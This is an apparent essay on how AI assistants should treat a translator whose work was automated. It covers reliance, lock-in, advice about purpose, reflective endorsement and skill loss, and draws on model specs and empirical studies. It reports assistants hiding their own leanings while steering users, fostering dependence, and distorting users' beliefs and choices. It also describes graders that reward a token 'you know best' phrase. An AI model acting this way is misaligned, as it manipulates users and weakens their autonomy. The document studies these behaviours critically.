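An assistant encourages reliance when it suggests, unprompted, that the translator stop drafting and send it everything. Few people defend this openly. carlolc comes closest, favoring "more offloading rather than less" by default and putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants to protect a skill. But carlolc is writing about students, and makes exceptions for early learning and for the few people, such as pilots and surgeons, who must cope when equipment fails. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes and disputes the argument that people should never drive again because machines do it so much more safely. That argument rests on danger to others, and could apply to the translator if machine drafts of safety instructions became reliably better than hers.

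The philosopher Vallier argues in *On the Noble Uses of AI* that some loss of skill is acceptable and sometimes beneficial, since mathematicians gave up mental arithmetic and went on to solve harder problems. But he also insists that people must remain able to question an AI's output and to stop using it, so his defense of offloading does not support an assistant that makes itself hard to give up.

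### What the developer gains

Developers have a financial reason to make leaving hard. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarises the economics of switching costs, meaning whatever a customer loses by changing supplier. These costs give a firm power over its existing customers and lead to an "invest then harvest" pattern, in which the firm spends money to win customers and later profits from those who can't easily leave. *Imposing AI* (2025) argues that companies already use AI features as an excuse to raise subscription fees. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that assistants give long answers to prolong conversations. But someone on a flat subscription costs the developer money with every page she translates, so the developer probably cares more that she renews than that she uses the assistant heavily.

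If a user loses her skill, the assistant's developer could charge her more. Suppose she earns $900 a month with the assistant and could earn $600 without it. She would pay at most $300 a month for it. If her skill fades until she could earn nothing without the assistant, she would pay up to $900, even though the assistant has not improved.

The usual reply is that competition prevents this. If a rival offers an equally good assistant for $20, her own developer can't charge much more than $20 plus what she would pay to avoid switching. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) gives this reply some support, finding that companies building their own software with AI can change AI providers fairly easily because several offer comparable models and the code is portable. The translator can also take her documents to another assistant.

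Competition also weakens a developer's motive to erode her skill deliberately. If she loses the skill, she will depend on AI assistants in general, so she could still switch to a rival's. The developer has more to gain from keeping her glossary, corrections and past conversations in a form she can't move to another assistant.

This protects her reasonably well while several good assistants compete and she picks her own. It protects her much less if the market shrinks to a few companies that raise prices together, because she is too small a customer to negotiate and her only alternative would be to work unaided, which she may no longer be able to do. The agency may also choose for her by requiring its translators to use one particular assistant. The agency is then the *operator*, a business that deploys an assistant to its own staff or customers. The developer has to please the agency, and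 the translator can switch only by giving up the work.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes a stronger protection, a fiduciary duty, which would require an assistant to put the user's best interests ahead of keeping the user engaged. The paper acknowledges that this duty could clash with what users say they want, and argues that a fiduciary should advise people and let them decide. The assistant would still translate the chapter, but it would also have to warn her before she dropped her last hand-translation customer. The assistant's developer would find it hard to justify keeping her glossary from her. The duty wouldn't raise the agency's rates, which depend on what other translators with assistants will accept.

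## Helping the user find a purpose

The translator's third request was "What do I do now?", and an assistant can't answer it by finishing a chapter or giving her a programming lesson. Her work gave her an income, but also deadlines, an agency that relied on her and something she was good at. Some people therefore think an assistant should also help her look for something else worth doing, whether or not it pays.

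The user may not need help finding a purpose. She might have a choir, two teenagers and a long list of unread books, and just be short of money. Plenty of retired people keep their sense of purpose without work. But if she does need this help, job adverts alone don't answer her question.

### What the work may have given her

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always notice, and that we should hasten its end. He worries more about automation outside work, which he thinks can block achievement, make the world harder to understand, take over our attention, manipulate us, and turn us into passive recipients of well-being.

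*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) examines a related argument by Danaher and Sven Nyholm that automation leaves people with fewer chances to achieve something meaningful at work. An achievement is roughly a worthwhile result that someone brings about through her own effort and not by luck. The translator could call a manual her own work when she translated all of it. If she only corrects nine sentences in a machine draft, the manual may be just as good, but she contributed less to it and put in less effort.

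Scripter finds the argument ambiguous. It could mean that such "achievement gaps" appear in some places, or that people lose more chances to achieve things than they gain. The translator has clearly lost some of those chances at the agency. But if she can now produce a working script for checking part names, which she couldn't do a year ago, she may not have lost much overall.

Being outperformed by an AI can still be enough to make someone stop. Lee Sedol, who won 18 world titles at the board game Go, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he ranked first among people. He could have kept playing and earning money from Go, so he seems to have lost something other than the activity or the income.

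In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers the extreme case, a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compared necessities such as earning the rent to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. Without such necessities, he said, people might become "contented pleasure blobs" unless something else gave their lives structure.

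The translator doesn't live in that world. She has lost a large piece of the exoskeleton, but she still has to earn the rent, and plenty of things still need a person to do them, such as sitting with a neighbour who has just come out of hospital.

### What could take its place

Bostrom is fairly optimistic that people could live well without being needed. One of his suggestions is "artificial purpose". A golfer, for example, adopts the goal of getting a ball into 18 holes and makes using only a club part of that goal, since otherwise she could carry the ball there. The translator could do the same by choosing to translate a novel without an assistant. As The Independent notes in an article on the book, nobody needs to climb Mount Everest either, but people find meaning in it.

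Bostrom acknowledges that some people will feel such purposes are fake, and he looks for more natural ones in people's ties to each other. If the translator's brother wants her to be the one who translates their grandmother's letters, an assistant can't do it for her, however good its translation is. Similarly, a congregation would not be keeping up its traditions if it had robots perform its rituals. Bostrom also expects "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, to matter more to people once urgent needs stop crowding them out.

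Danaher considers two other possibilities. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, or they could retreat into virtual worlds. He favours the virtual worlds, though he grants that this looks at first like giving up.

An assistant couldn't simply pass these ideas on. Someone who has just lost her main customer won't welcome a suggestion to play golf. Bostrom describes a world where nobody has to work for a living, so an assistant that applied his ideas too early could steer her away from paid work that she needs and could still get. Danaher's fear that people will become passive recipients of what machines make would also apply to her purpose if an assistant chose it for her.

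### Whether the assistant should have a view

Many people would say that how the translator lives is none of the assistant's business. Political philosophers have long discussed a similar principle for governments. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) quotes a version that forbids justifying political principles by claiming that one conception of the good life is superior. An assistant that followed this principle would tell the translator about courses, vacancies and volunteer groups without implying that starting a business is a better use of her time than looking after her father.

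*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* concludes that developers can only approximate political neutrality, but that the attempt is often worthwhile. An assistant giving advice about purpose faces the same difficulty. If a user asks for ideas and the assistant gives her five, it has left out hundreds, and if it includes volunteering but leaves out prayer, it has taken a position of sorts.

Assistants also have leanings that they seldom mention. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 220 contested questions. Each model first had to choose a side. In fresh conversations, the models then argued for an assigned side or helped a user who leaned one way to think the question through. All six could argue either side at full strength. But when they helped a user to think, they criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if they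 had earlier picked the other side, and 16% of the time if they had picked the same one. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view.

When the decision was the user's own, the models gave the user's leaning even less weight. Some were much more open about this than others. Claude Sonnet 5 stated a view as its own in half of these replies and Grok 4.6 in 2%, a difference that Pradhan and colleagues attribute to training. Their questions covered topics such as public policy, moral dilemmas and software design, but not what to do with one's life. Still, the models pushed their views hardest on the moral dilemmas, and questions about purpose seem closer to those than to questions about software design. A developer that wants a neutral assistant would have to check how it behaves, since an instruction to stay neutral might only make its leanings harder to see.

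Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should support human flourishing without imposing any one idea of it. They care most about who decides. The translator consents to guidance if she asks for an assistant that holds her to her own long-term goals, but a company that sets those goals for her is imposing them, even if it means well. They also accept that some people will want an assistant that just follows instructions.

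This would make purpose advice an optional setting, like a study mode, and the people who have given up on finding anything to do may be the least likely to turn it on.

### Advice from the product that took the work

Even good advice can come from the wrong source. If the agency's manager called the translator a week after cutting her work and suggested that she try pottery, she could reasonably hang up, even if pottery was a good idea. An AI assistant is in much the same position, particularly if the agency uses the same assistant she does.

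This is partly a matter of manners, and an assistant can largely avoid giving offence by waiting until she asks. The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. The developer sells the thing that replaced her, and it might well prefer that she take up pottery rather than join a translators' association or campaign for a tax on automation. An assistant could serve that interest without lying, by mentioning pottery first and the association last, or not at all. So if she asks what she could do now, a fair answer has to include some options the developer wouldn't welcome. The same caution applies to *Positive Alignment*, because several of its authors work for AI companies.

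People tend to be less reluctant to take advice from an AI once they have read the advice. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports research in which 72% of one group said they would not prefer an AI's response. This fell to 53% among people who compared actual pieces of advice and knew the source of each, and to 46% among those who didn't know the sources. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted replies on Reddit, including for warmth.

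These results show that the advice can be good enough to win people over. The objection about standing remains, because the translator could find the advice useful and still think this adviser had no business giving it. The results also don't show how someone who had just lost her living to the same technology would react.

### Offering, answering and asking

How much these objections matter depends on who brings the subject up. If she pastes in a chapter and says nothing else, an assistant that returned it with a paragraph about finding meaning after work would be presuming a lot, and she would probably find it creepy. If she mentions that this is her last chapter and she has no idea what comes next, a single sentence offering to talk about it seems decent, since she can ignore it.

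If a user asks "What do I do now?", she has invited an answer, and staying neutral is a poor reason not to give one. Always turning the question back to her would be tiresome. The assistant could say which options look promising to it and why, and make clear that this is its opinion. Giving reasons makes the advice easier to accept or reject. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

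The assistant could also ask questions and leave the conclusion to her. It might ask which parts of the job she would have done without pay, and how long she can pay the rent. The question about rent should probably come first, because someone with two months' savings needs to look for a job, while someone with two years' savings has time to think. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues for AI that leaves people to form their own judgments. It contrasts this with nudging, in which someone who has a view about what is good for people arranges their options so that they tend to choose it.

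Questions can also steer the user. For example, asking "What would your children say?" suggests that the children's opinion should count. Since models criticise a position without admitting that they favour the other one, they could presumably also hide a preference in their choice of questions. Even so, a question leaves the user freer than a recommendation does, because the user can give an answer that the assistant didn't expect.

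### What people do with a chatbot's advice

People often report acting on personal advice from an AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers also varied how cautious and how concrete the chatbot's advice was meant to be, and whether it could see participants' questionnaire answers about themselves.

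Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. For career advice, the figure was 64.8%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, which is worrying if the advice is to retrain or move house. Giving the AI access to personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The difference is small, but an assistant that had worked with the translator for a year would know far more about her than it could learn from a questionnaire.

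The advice didn't leave people any happier than a chat about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who didn't. But this was equally true in the hobby group, so perhaps people who are ready to change something are about to feel better anyway.

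Nobody had instructed the chatbot to give the hobby group advice, but it offered some in roughly four exchanges out of ten, and 59.5% of the group later said they had followed it. If an assistant mentions volunteering in a conversation about gardening, quite a few people are likely to try it. Unrequested advice is more powerful than it seems, so developers should be careful about allowing it.

Three weeks is too short to find a new occupation, and the participants were members of the general public, most with fairly modest problems. Everyone in the trial talked to the chatbot, so Luettgau and colleagues can't say whether either kind of conversation was better than none. The trial is good evidence that one conversation can change what people do, but much weaker evidence about whether months of patient help could restore a lost sense of purpose.

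### Programmes for people out of work

Programmes that help unemployed people look for work have a better record, though their aim is narrower. *Effectiveness of job search interventions* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2014) combined the results of 47 such programmes. Participants' odds of finding a job were 2.67 times as high as those of the control groups. For example, if 40 in 100 people would have found work without a programme, about 64 in 100 would find it with one.

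The programmes raised employment only when they both taught skills and strengthened motivation. Teaching people how to look for work and present themselves helped, as did setting goals, building confidence and enlisting support from others. JOBS II, which University of Michigan researchers tested in the 1990s, is a well-known programme that did both. Its seminars let unemployed people practise looking for work and prepared them for rejection.

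An assistant should therefore treat "What do I do now?" as both a practical and a personal question. A user who has stopped applying for jobs may need encouragement before a list of vacancies is useful, but encouragement alone won't help much if their CV is bad. The programmes helped middle-aged people less than younger or older ones, so the translator, at 46, might gain less than the average participant. They also helped people more if they had been out of work for only a short time, so she has reason to start soon.

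It is easy to tell whether a job-search programme has worked, because people either find jobs or they don't, but there is no such simple test for whether someone has found a purpose. These programmes also prepared people for jobs that existed. If AI is automating similar occupations too, better interview technique may mostly affect which applicants get the few remaining jobs.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

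An adviser can also help so much that the decisions are no longer the user's own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. By this definition, the translator could forget how to translate without becoming less empowered, unless she needed the skill to understand her situation or act on what she cares about.

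Anthropic, Claude's developer, illustrates the three distortions with examples of someone deciding whether to quit a job. The table gives these examples and shows how often conversations had the potential for each distortion.

| Distortion | In a decision about quitting a job | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude misleads the person about their suitability for other roles | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
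| Value judgment | The person starts to put titles or pay above the creative fulfilment they actually value | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | Claude drafts a cover letter that stresses qualifications the person isn't sure of and leaves out their real motives, and they send it as written | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model first screened out those where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each distortion and described what had happened, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into common patterns. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

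These rates also measure only potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that users regretted in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and comments afterwards included "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

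Users mostly asked Claude what they should do and accepted its answer, without Claude pushing them. A single question of this kind would rate near the bottom of the scale. The classifiers gave higher ratings to users who regularly handed over important decisions or who came back for instructions before each step.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those on education and career. The lower figure may not apply to a translator who has lost her occupation and asks what to do now. Education and career came up in nearly two-fifths of all conversations, so the category presumably includes a lot of homework and routine paperwork. She may have more in common with the people asking about their relationships. Distortion was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, including people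 going through a major upheaval in their lives.

### What users liked and what training rewards

Users can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Among the conversations they rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this was true of all three kinds of distortion. The share fell below average where users showed signs of having actually acted or judged against their own values. It stayed above average where users had come to believe something false, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

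These users may simply have wanted direction. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and a tired translator might be grateful to be told which job advert to answer. People also choose which conversations to rate, and they weren't comparing the reply they got with a less directive one.

The ratings matter because developers use such feedback to train assistants. They often train a *preference model* on people's ratings of responses, then use it to score an assistant's answers in training. If people like it when an assistant takes over, this training could teach the assistant to do so.

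Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour disempowering ones. They selected 360 artificial prompts that tended to draw out disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The preference model then picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. If it tended to score disempowering answers above the others, it would pick them more often as the sets grew, and less often if it scored them lower. The rate changed little in either direction. The preference model scored such answers less favourably than users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

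The model grading the answers was also unreliable. It sometimes gave different verdicts on two replies with the same advice because one of them added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained by a grader like this might just learn to add the phrase.

Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was because Claude changed, different people were using it, or users had become more willing to discuss personal matters and rate the result. The study covers one company's product, so other assistants may do better or worse. Some of the study's authors work for that company.

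### The same advice to millions of people

Career advice that is sensible for one user can be bad advice to give to everyone in the same position. Suppose an assistant tells 10,000 translators to move into managing manufacturers' approved terms, and 65% follow the advice, about the share who followed career advice in the GPT-4o trial. Then 6,500 people would compete for what may be a few hundred jobs.

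People's lives might also become more alike, though the evidence for this comes from other activities. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that working with an AI assistant can make people's writing or creative ideas more similar. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated model produced texts that leaned towards its opinions.

Research on financial advice is a little closer to real life. According to MIT Sloan, researchers asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and gave these to recent models from OpenAI and Google. They then simulated what would happen to people who kept asking for and following the advice from age 22 to 89. Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the models nudged people towards the same sound habits, such as spending less and holding more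 shares. But women and people who knew less about finance got advice that would leave them with less wealth. So an adviser that many people share can push them all in one direction and still serve some of them worse than others.

It would do little harm if everyone saved a bit more for retirement, but something would be lost if most former translators ended up with the same few hobbies. People's choices were never very varied, though. Many people do what their parents did or what a friend suggested, and an assistant that knows about thousands of occupations could widen the range they consider.

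The narrowing would probably be worst if most people used one assistant and it answered "What do I do now?" with the same short list each time. Competition would help somewhat, because different developers' models tend to suggest different things. It might help more if the assistant asked questions first. One translator might say she misses the language and another that she misses having someone wait for her work, and a sensible assistant would suggest different things to each.

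## Following what the user would endorse on reflection

Two translators who lose the same agency as a client could want opposite things from an assistant. A year later, one might be glad that it had talked her into drafting by hand, while the other might be glad that it had translated the chapters for her and left her evenings free. People who hold the fourth view think both could be right, and want the assistant to follow each woman's *reflective endorsement*, the approval she would give after thinking it over.

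On this view, the assistant should do what the user would endorse on reflection. That can differ from what she asks for, because people make requests in a hurry or on a false assumption. The standard is still her own judgment, not the developer's idea of what is good for her. The right response could therefore be a finished chapter, a lesson or a conversation about purpose, depending on the person and sometimes on the day.

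### Anthropic's test for reliance

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the specification Anthropic uses in training Claude, applies this standard to reliance. It says Claude should not flatter users or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest, and it defines acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a person who wants some code may not want to learn how to write it.

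They treat the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that engagement or dependence isn't in the person's interest. Their example is someone who relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

A translator who pastes in a chapter is much like a person who asks for code without wanting to learn to program, so Claude should translate it. If she has said she wants to stay good at translating, Claude should help her do that. If she asks "Should I keep my skill up?", her case falls between the two, since she has raised the subject without saying what she wants. The provision about what Claude can reasonably infer about a user's interests matters most for displaced users, but it is also the vaguest. For example, a translator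 who sends Claude every chapter for two years may be drifting into dependence, or she may have thought about it and decided she doesn't mind.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good, and not like media that people use compulsively and to their long-term harm. They also call paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and they tell Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. They want Claude to avoid both encouraging compulsive use and being paternalistic by drawing on what people already know about being a good presence in someone's life, which includes honesty and support for a person's growth.

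An operator may restrict Claude to the product's main purpose, and Claude generally follows an operator's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. If the agency provided the assistant and told it only to translate and check manuals, Claude would probably comply. A translator who would, on reflection, want coaching would then have to get it elsewhere.

Anthropic concedes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's answers might not always match these ideals. The company doesn't seem to have replaced the text since January. In late November 2026, the web page for *Claude's Constitution* still had almost the same preface and no notice of a newer edition.

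### OpenAI's defaults

OpenAI has put more weight on the user's freedom to choose. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes the assistant as a tool and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Users can't override its most basic rules, which mostly prohibit serious harms, but much of the rest consists of defaults. Users can override some of these only with an explicit instruction. For others, called guidelines, context is enough, so a user who asks the assistant to play a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. OpenAI prefers to write as many instructions as possible as guidelines, partly to avoid paternalism.

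In one of its examples, a default has to settle whether a request for code gets runnable code or a detailed explanation. The same choice arises when the translator asks for her script. Under OpenAI's scheme, she could turn the explanations on or off by writing a sentence.

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, OpenAI added principles on supporting users' own understanding and decisions. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five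 core values* (2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

To support agency in this sense, an assistant must do more than let users customise it. The translator could have complete control over her assistant's settings and still be less able to act for herself, because she could not translate a page without it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new version in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. If someone wants to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will conclude "as a decision the user has already made".

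OpenAI asks its models to help the user reflect, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to estimate what the user would conclude. Either company's assistant would probably translate the chapter, but they might treat a user who has said nothing about her skill for two years differently. Claude would have reason not to encourage her reliance if it infers that she wouldn't endorse it. OpenAI's model could raise the subject but would have to wait for her answer.

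Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of these, since most people have sent one and know how it feels the next day. Few people have given up a skill they spent twenty years learning, so the translator has much less experience to judge by.

OpenAI has written about dependence mostly in terms of companionship and affection. In October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages the assistant from behaving in ways that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on it. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

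Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of the task. People could keep that control while losing every skill the model had taken over, so the ranking doesn't settle how far a user should rely on the model.

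Neither Anthropic's passage on reliance nor OpenAI's passage on reflection mentions people whose work an AI system has taken over. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand people's values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. For now, those situations include responding to displaced users.

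### Informed preferences and a person's good

Philosophers have long used a similar idea to define what is good for someone. On an *informed-preference* account, a person's good is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1874) discussed a version in which she accurately foresees the consequences of every option and fully imagines what each would be like.

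Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk would be hard on his stomach and that clear fluids would help. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want for the Lonnie who is actually ill, rather than for his informed self. The distinction matters for an assistant because a translator who knew everything would have no use for a programming lesson, but she might well want one for herself as she is now.

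The account explains how getting what you want can be bad for you, without letting anyone else decide what is good for you. But it puts very few limits on what can count as good. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepts that counting grass is therefore good for him. Critics think a theory of the good life should imply that he is missing something.

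Other critics doubt that anyone could be informed enough to compare two lives properly, since that would require knowing what each is like from the inside. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that experiencing one life could spoil a person's appreciation of the other. Rosati (1995) adds in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that someone who had absorbed all this information might have become so different that the actual person would have no reason to accept her judgment.

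These last two objections are less serious for an assistant than for a theory. The assistant only needs to decide whether to say something about practice, so it could use a modest standard, such as what the translator would think after a quiet weekend considering the main facts. But her conclusion would then depend heavily on who picks the facts. If she reads mostly about how skills fade, she may decide to practise, and if she reads mostly about what agencies now pay, she may decide not to bother.

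### Guessing the verdict from a pasted chapter

An assistant usually has very little evidence of what a user would think after time to reflect. It may have only a chapter and a four-word instruction. How sure it needs to be depends on how much a wrong guess would harm the user.

Suppose p is the probability that a user would approve of an interruption on reflection, B is what she gains if she would, and C is what she loses if she wouldn't. Interrupting is worthwhile on average only if pB > (1 − p)C. If 1 in 20 people who paste in a chapter would approve of an assistant that made them draft a page first, each of them must gain more than 19 times what each of the others loses. That is very unlikely when the others have a deadline. A one-sentence offer of practice takes a couple of seconds to read, so it could be worthwhile even if only 1 in 20 would approve, but not if the assistant repeated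 it with every chapter.

The 1 in 20 figure is invented, and nobody seems to know the real one for displaced users. It may differ between a 28-year-old new to the trade and a 63-year-old about to leave it.

Memory of past conversations would help. OpenAI's new version has several pages on using such context, which Mowshowitz summarises as adapting to information about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. If the translator said in March that she would hate to lose her French, that is good evidence of what she would endorse, and much stronger than six months of pasted chapters, which may only show that she was busy.

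The assistant could also ask the translator. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants its model to check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. Asking can get her actual view, but on a Friday afternoon she may say whatever gets her the chapter fastest. The assistant would probably do better to ask once, when no deadline is near, and remember the answer.

An assistant that guesses may also mistake its own opinion for the translator's. Pradhan and colleagues found that models seldom disclose their leanings, and one that favours practice could easily conclude that she would favour it too if she thought about it. She can more easily argue with the assistant's opinion that she should practise than with its claim about what she would think if she were wiser. For this reason, OpenAI's approach seems safer than Anthropic's when the assistant knows little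 about the user, although a model could still slant the facts it offers.

### When people come to want less

A better-informed guess could still mislead the assistant, because people tend to stop wanting what they can't get. Elster (1983) calls the resulting wishes *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who, without choosing to change his mind, comes to believe that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen (1987), in *On Ethics and Economics*, includes "the hardened unemployed" among people who survive by learning to take pleasure in small mercies. He argues that it would be deeply mistaken to treat their loss as small because they have learned to bear it.

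In her first month without the agency's work, the translator might have wanted a new trade and been willing to study for it. After a year of rejections, she might say that correcting a few drafts a month suits her. Even after thinking it over calmly with all her facts right, she could sincerely endorse an assistant that does the rest of the work and never mentions retraining. An assistant guided by reflective endorsement could therefore offer people less as they lose hope.

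One response is to judge people's lives partly by something other than their preferences. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum (2000) lists capabilities she thinks every person should have, even if they have learned to live without them. Anthropic's phrase "genuine interest" leaves some room for such a standard, since what is in someone's interest might differ from what she would endorse. But an assistant that worked through such a list with the translator would be doing what Askell and colleagues call disrespectful.

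The assistant could also be wrong about the translator. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, Barnes (2009) objects to the way people dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation, often because they assume that disability must make a life worse. Someone who assumes that a life with little paid work must be a bad one could dismiss the translator's contentment in the same way, when she may have found that she likes having her afternoons free.

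Elster offers a way to tell some of these cases apart. People who adapt without noticing tend to belittle what they can't have, while people who deliberately change their aims tend to find more value in what they can have. If she talks happily about her allotment, that is a better sign than if she keeps saying that translation was never a real career. But an assistant would have only a few remarks to judge from, and many contented people also belittle their old jobs.

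A stronger test is to give her a real alternative. Elster thinks a preference is less suspect if the person was free to do something else, and an assistant can sometimes provide some of that freedom. It could find a funded course that takes people in their forties, or a manufacturer that needs someone to manage its approved terms, and tell her about it once. If she turns down something she could have, sour grapes is a less likely explanation. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's model is also supposed to check with users when there is a new opportunity they might want. Under that rule, an assistant could mention the course or the job without judging whether she has given up.

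A general suggestion that she retrain would be a poor test of what she would endorse on reflection, because she has probably heard it before and has good reason to doubt it. If her town has no courses and no vacancies, the assistant may have no realistic option to offer.

### When the assistant has changed the judge

Long use of an assistant might also change the judgment the translator would use to approve or disapprove of it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who lost access to an assistant did worse and gave up on problems more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. They measured persistence on short tasks, not values, so this is only indirect evidence. But if years of instant drafts changed the translator's sense of how much effort is reasonable, she might come to find an hour with a dictionary absurd. She would then approve of her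 reliance partly because it had changed her judgment.

Her satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem, because users in the study by Sharma and colleagues tended to rate conversations highly even when Claude might have distorted their judgment.

A changed judgment isn't necessarily a worse one, though. Twenty years of translating also changed what she cares about, and that is no reason to dismiss her opinion of translation. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, proposes that a desire is, roughly, a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process. If the translator stopped drafting because she found she preferred gardening, she would probably accept how that happened. She would probably object if she learned that the assistant had praised her for delegating every time she hesitated.

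By the time a user reflects on having her work automated, the automation has already shaped her judgment. A partial remedy is to ask her early what she wants to still be able to do without the assistant. In her first month with it, she could write down, for example, that she wants to be able to translate a pump manual on her own. A year later, the assistant could show her the note and ask if she still wants this.

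Her earlier opinion shouldn't automatically take precedence. She wrote the note before she knew what living with the assistant would be like, and she may have learned something about herself since. But if she now disagrees with the note, she has a specific reason to think about what changed, without the assistant having to guess at her reasons. When the assistant asks matters more than how it words the question. If it waits five years, she may find that she wants the skill back but that relearning it would take months she can't spare.

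## Whether using an assistant erodes skill

The translator would need months to relearn her trade only if she had lost much of it, and it isn't obvious that she would. Most experiments on AI and skill have studied people learning something new, partly because a learner's progress shows within an hour. These experiments test whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill in the first place (never-skilling). The translator learned her trade long ago, so studies of experienced workers are more relevant to her, but there are fewer of them and their results conflict.

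### Fractions, with the assistant taken away

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. In the first, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

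People who had just lost the assistant solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%. The control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign of giving up. But some people may have skipped because they were annoyed at losing the tool, not because they had become worse at fractions.

Liu and colleagues also point out a flaw in the comparison. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This check and another for attention excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions, which would have lowered its score even if the assistant did no harm.

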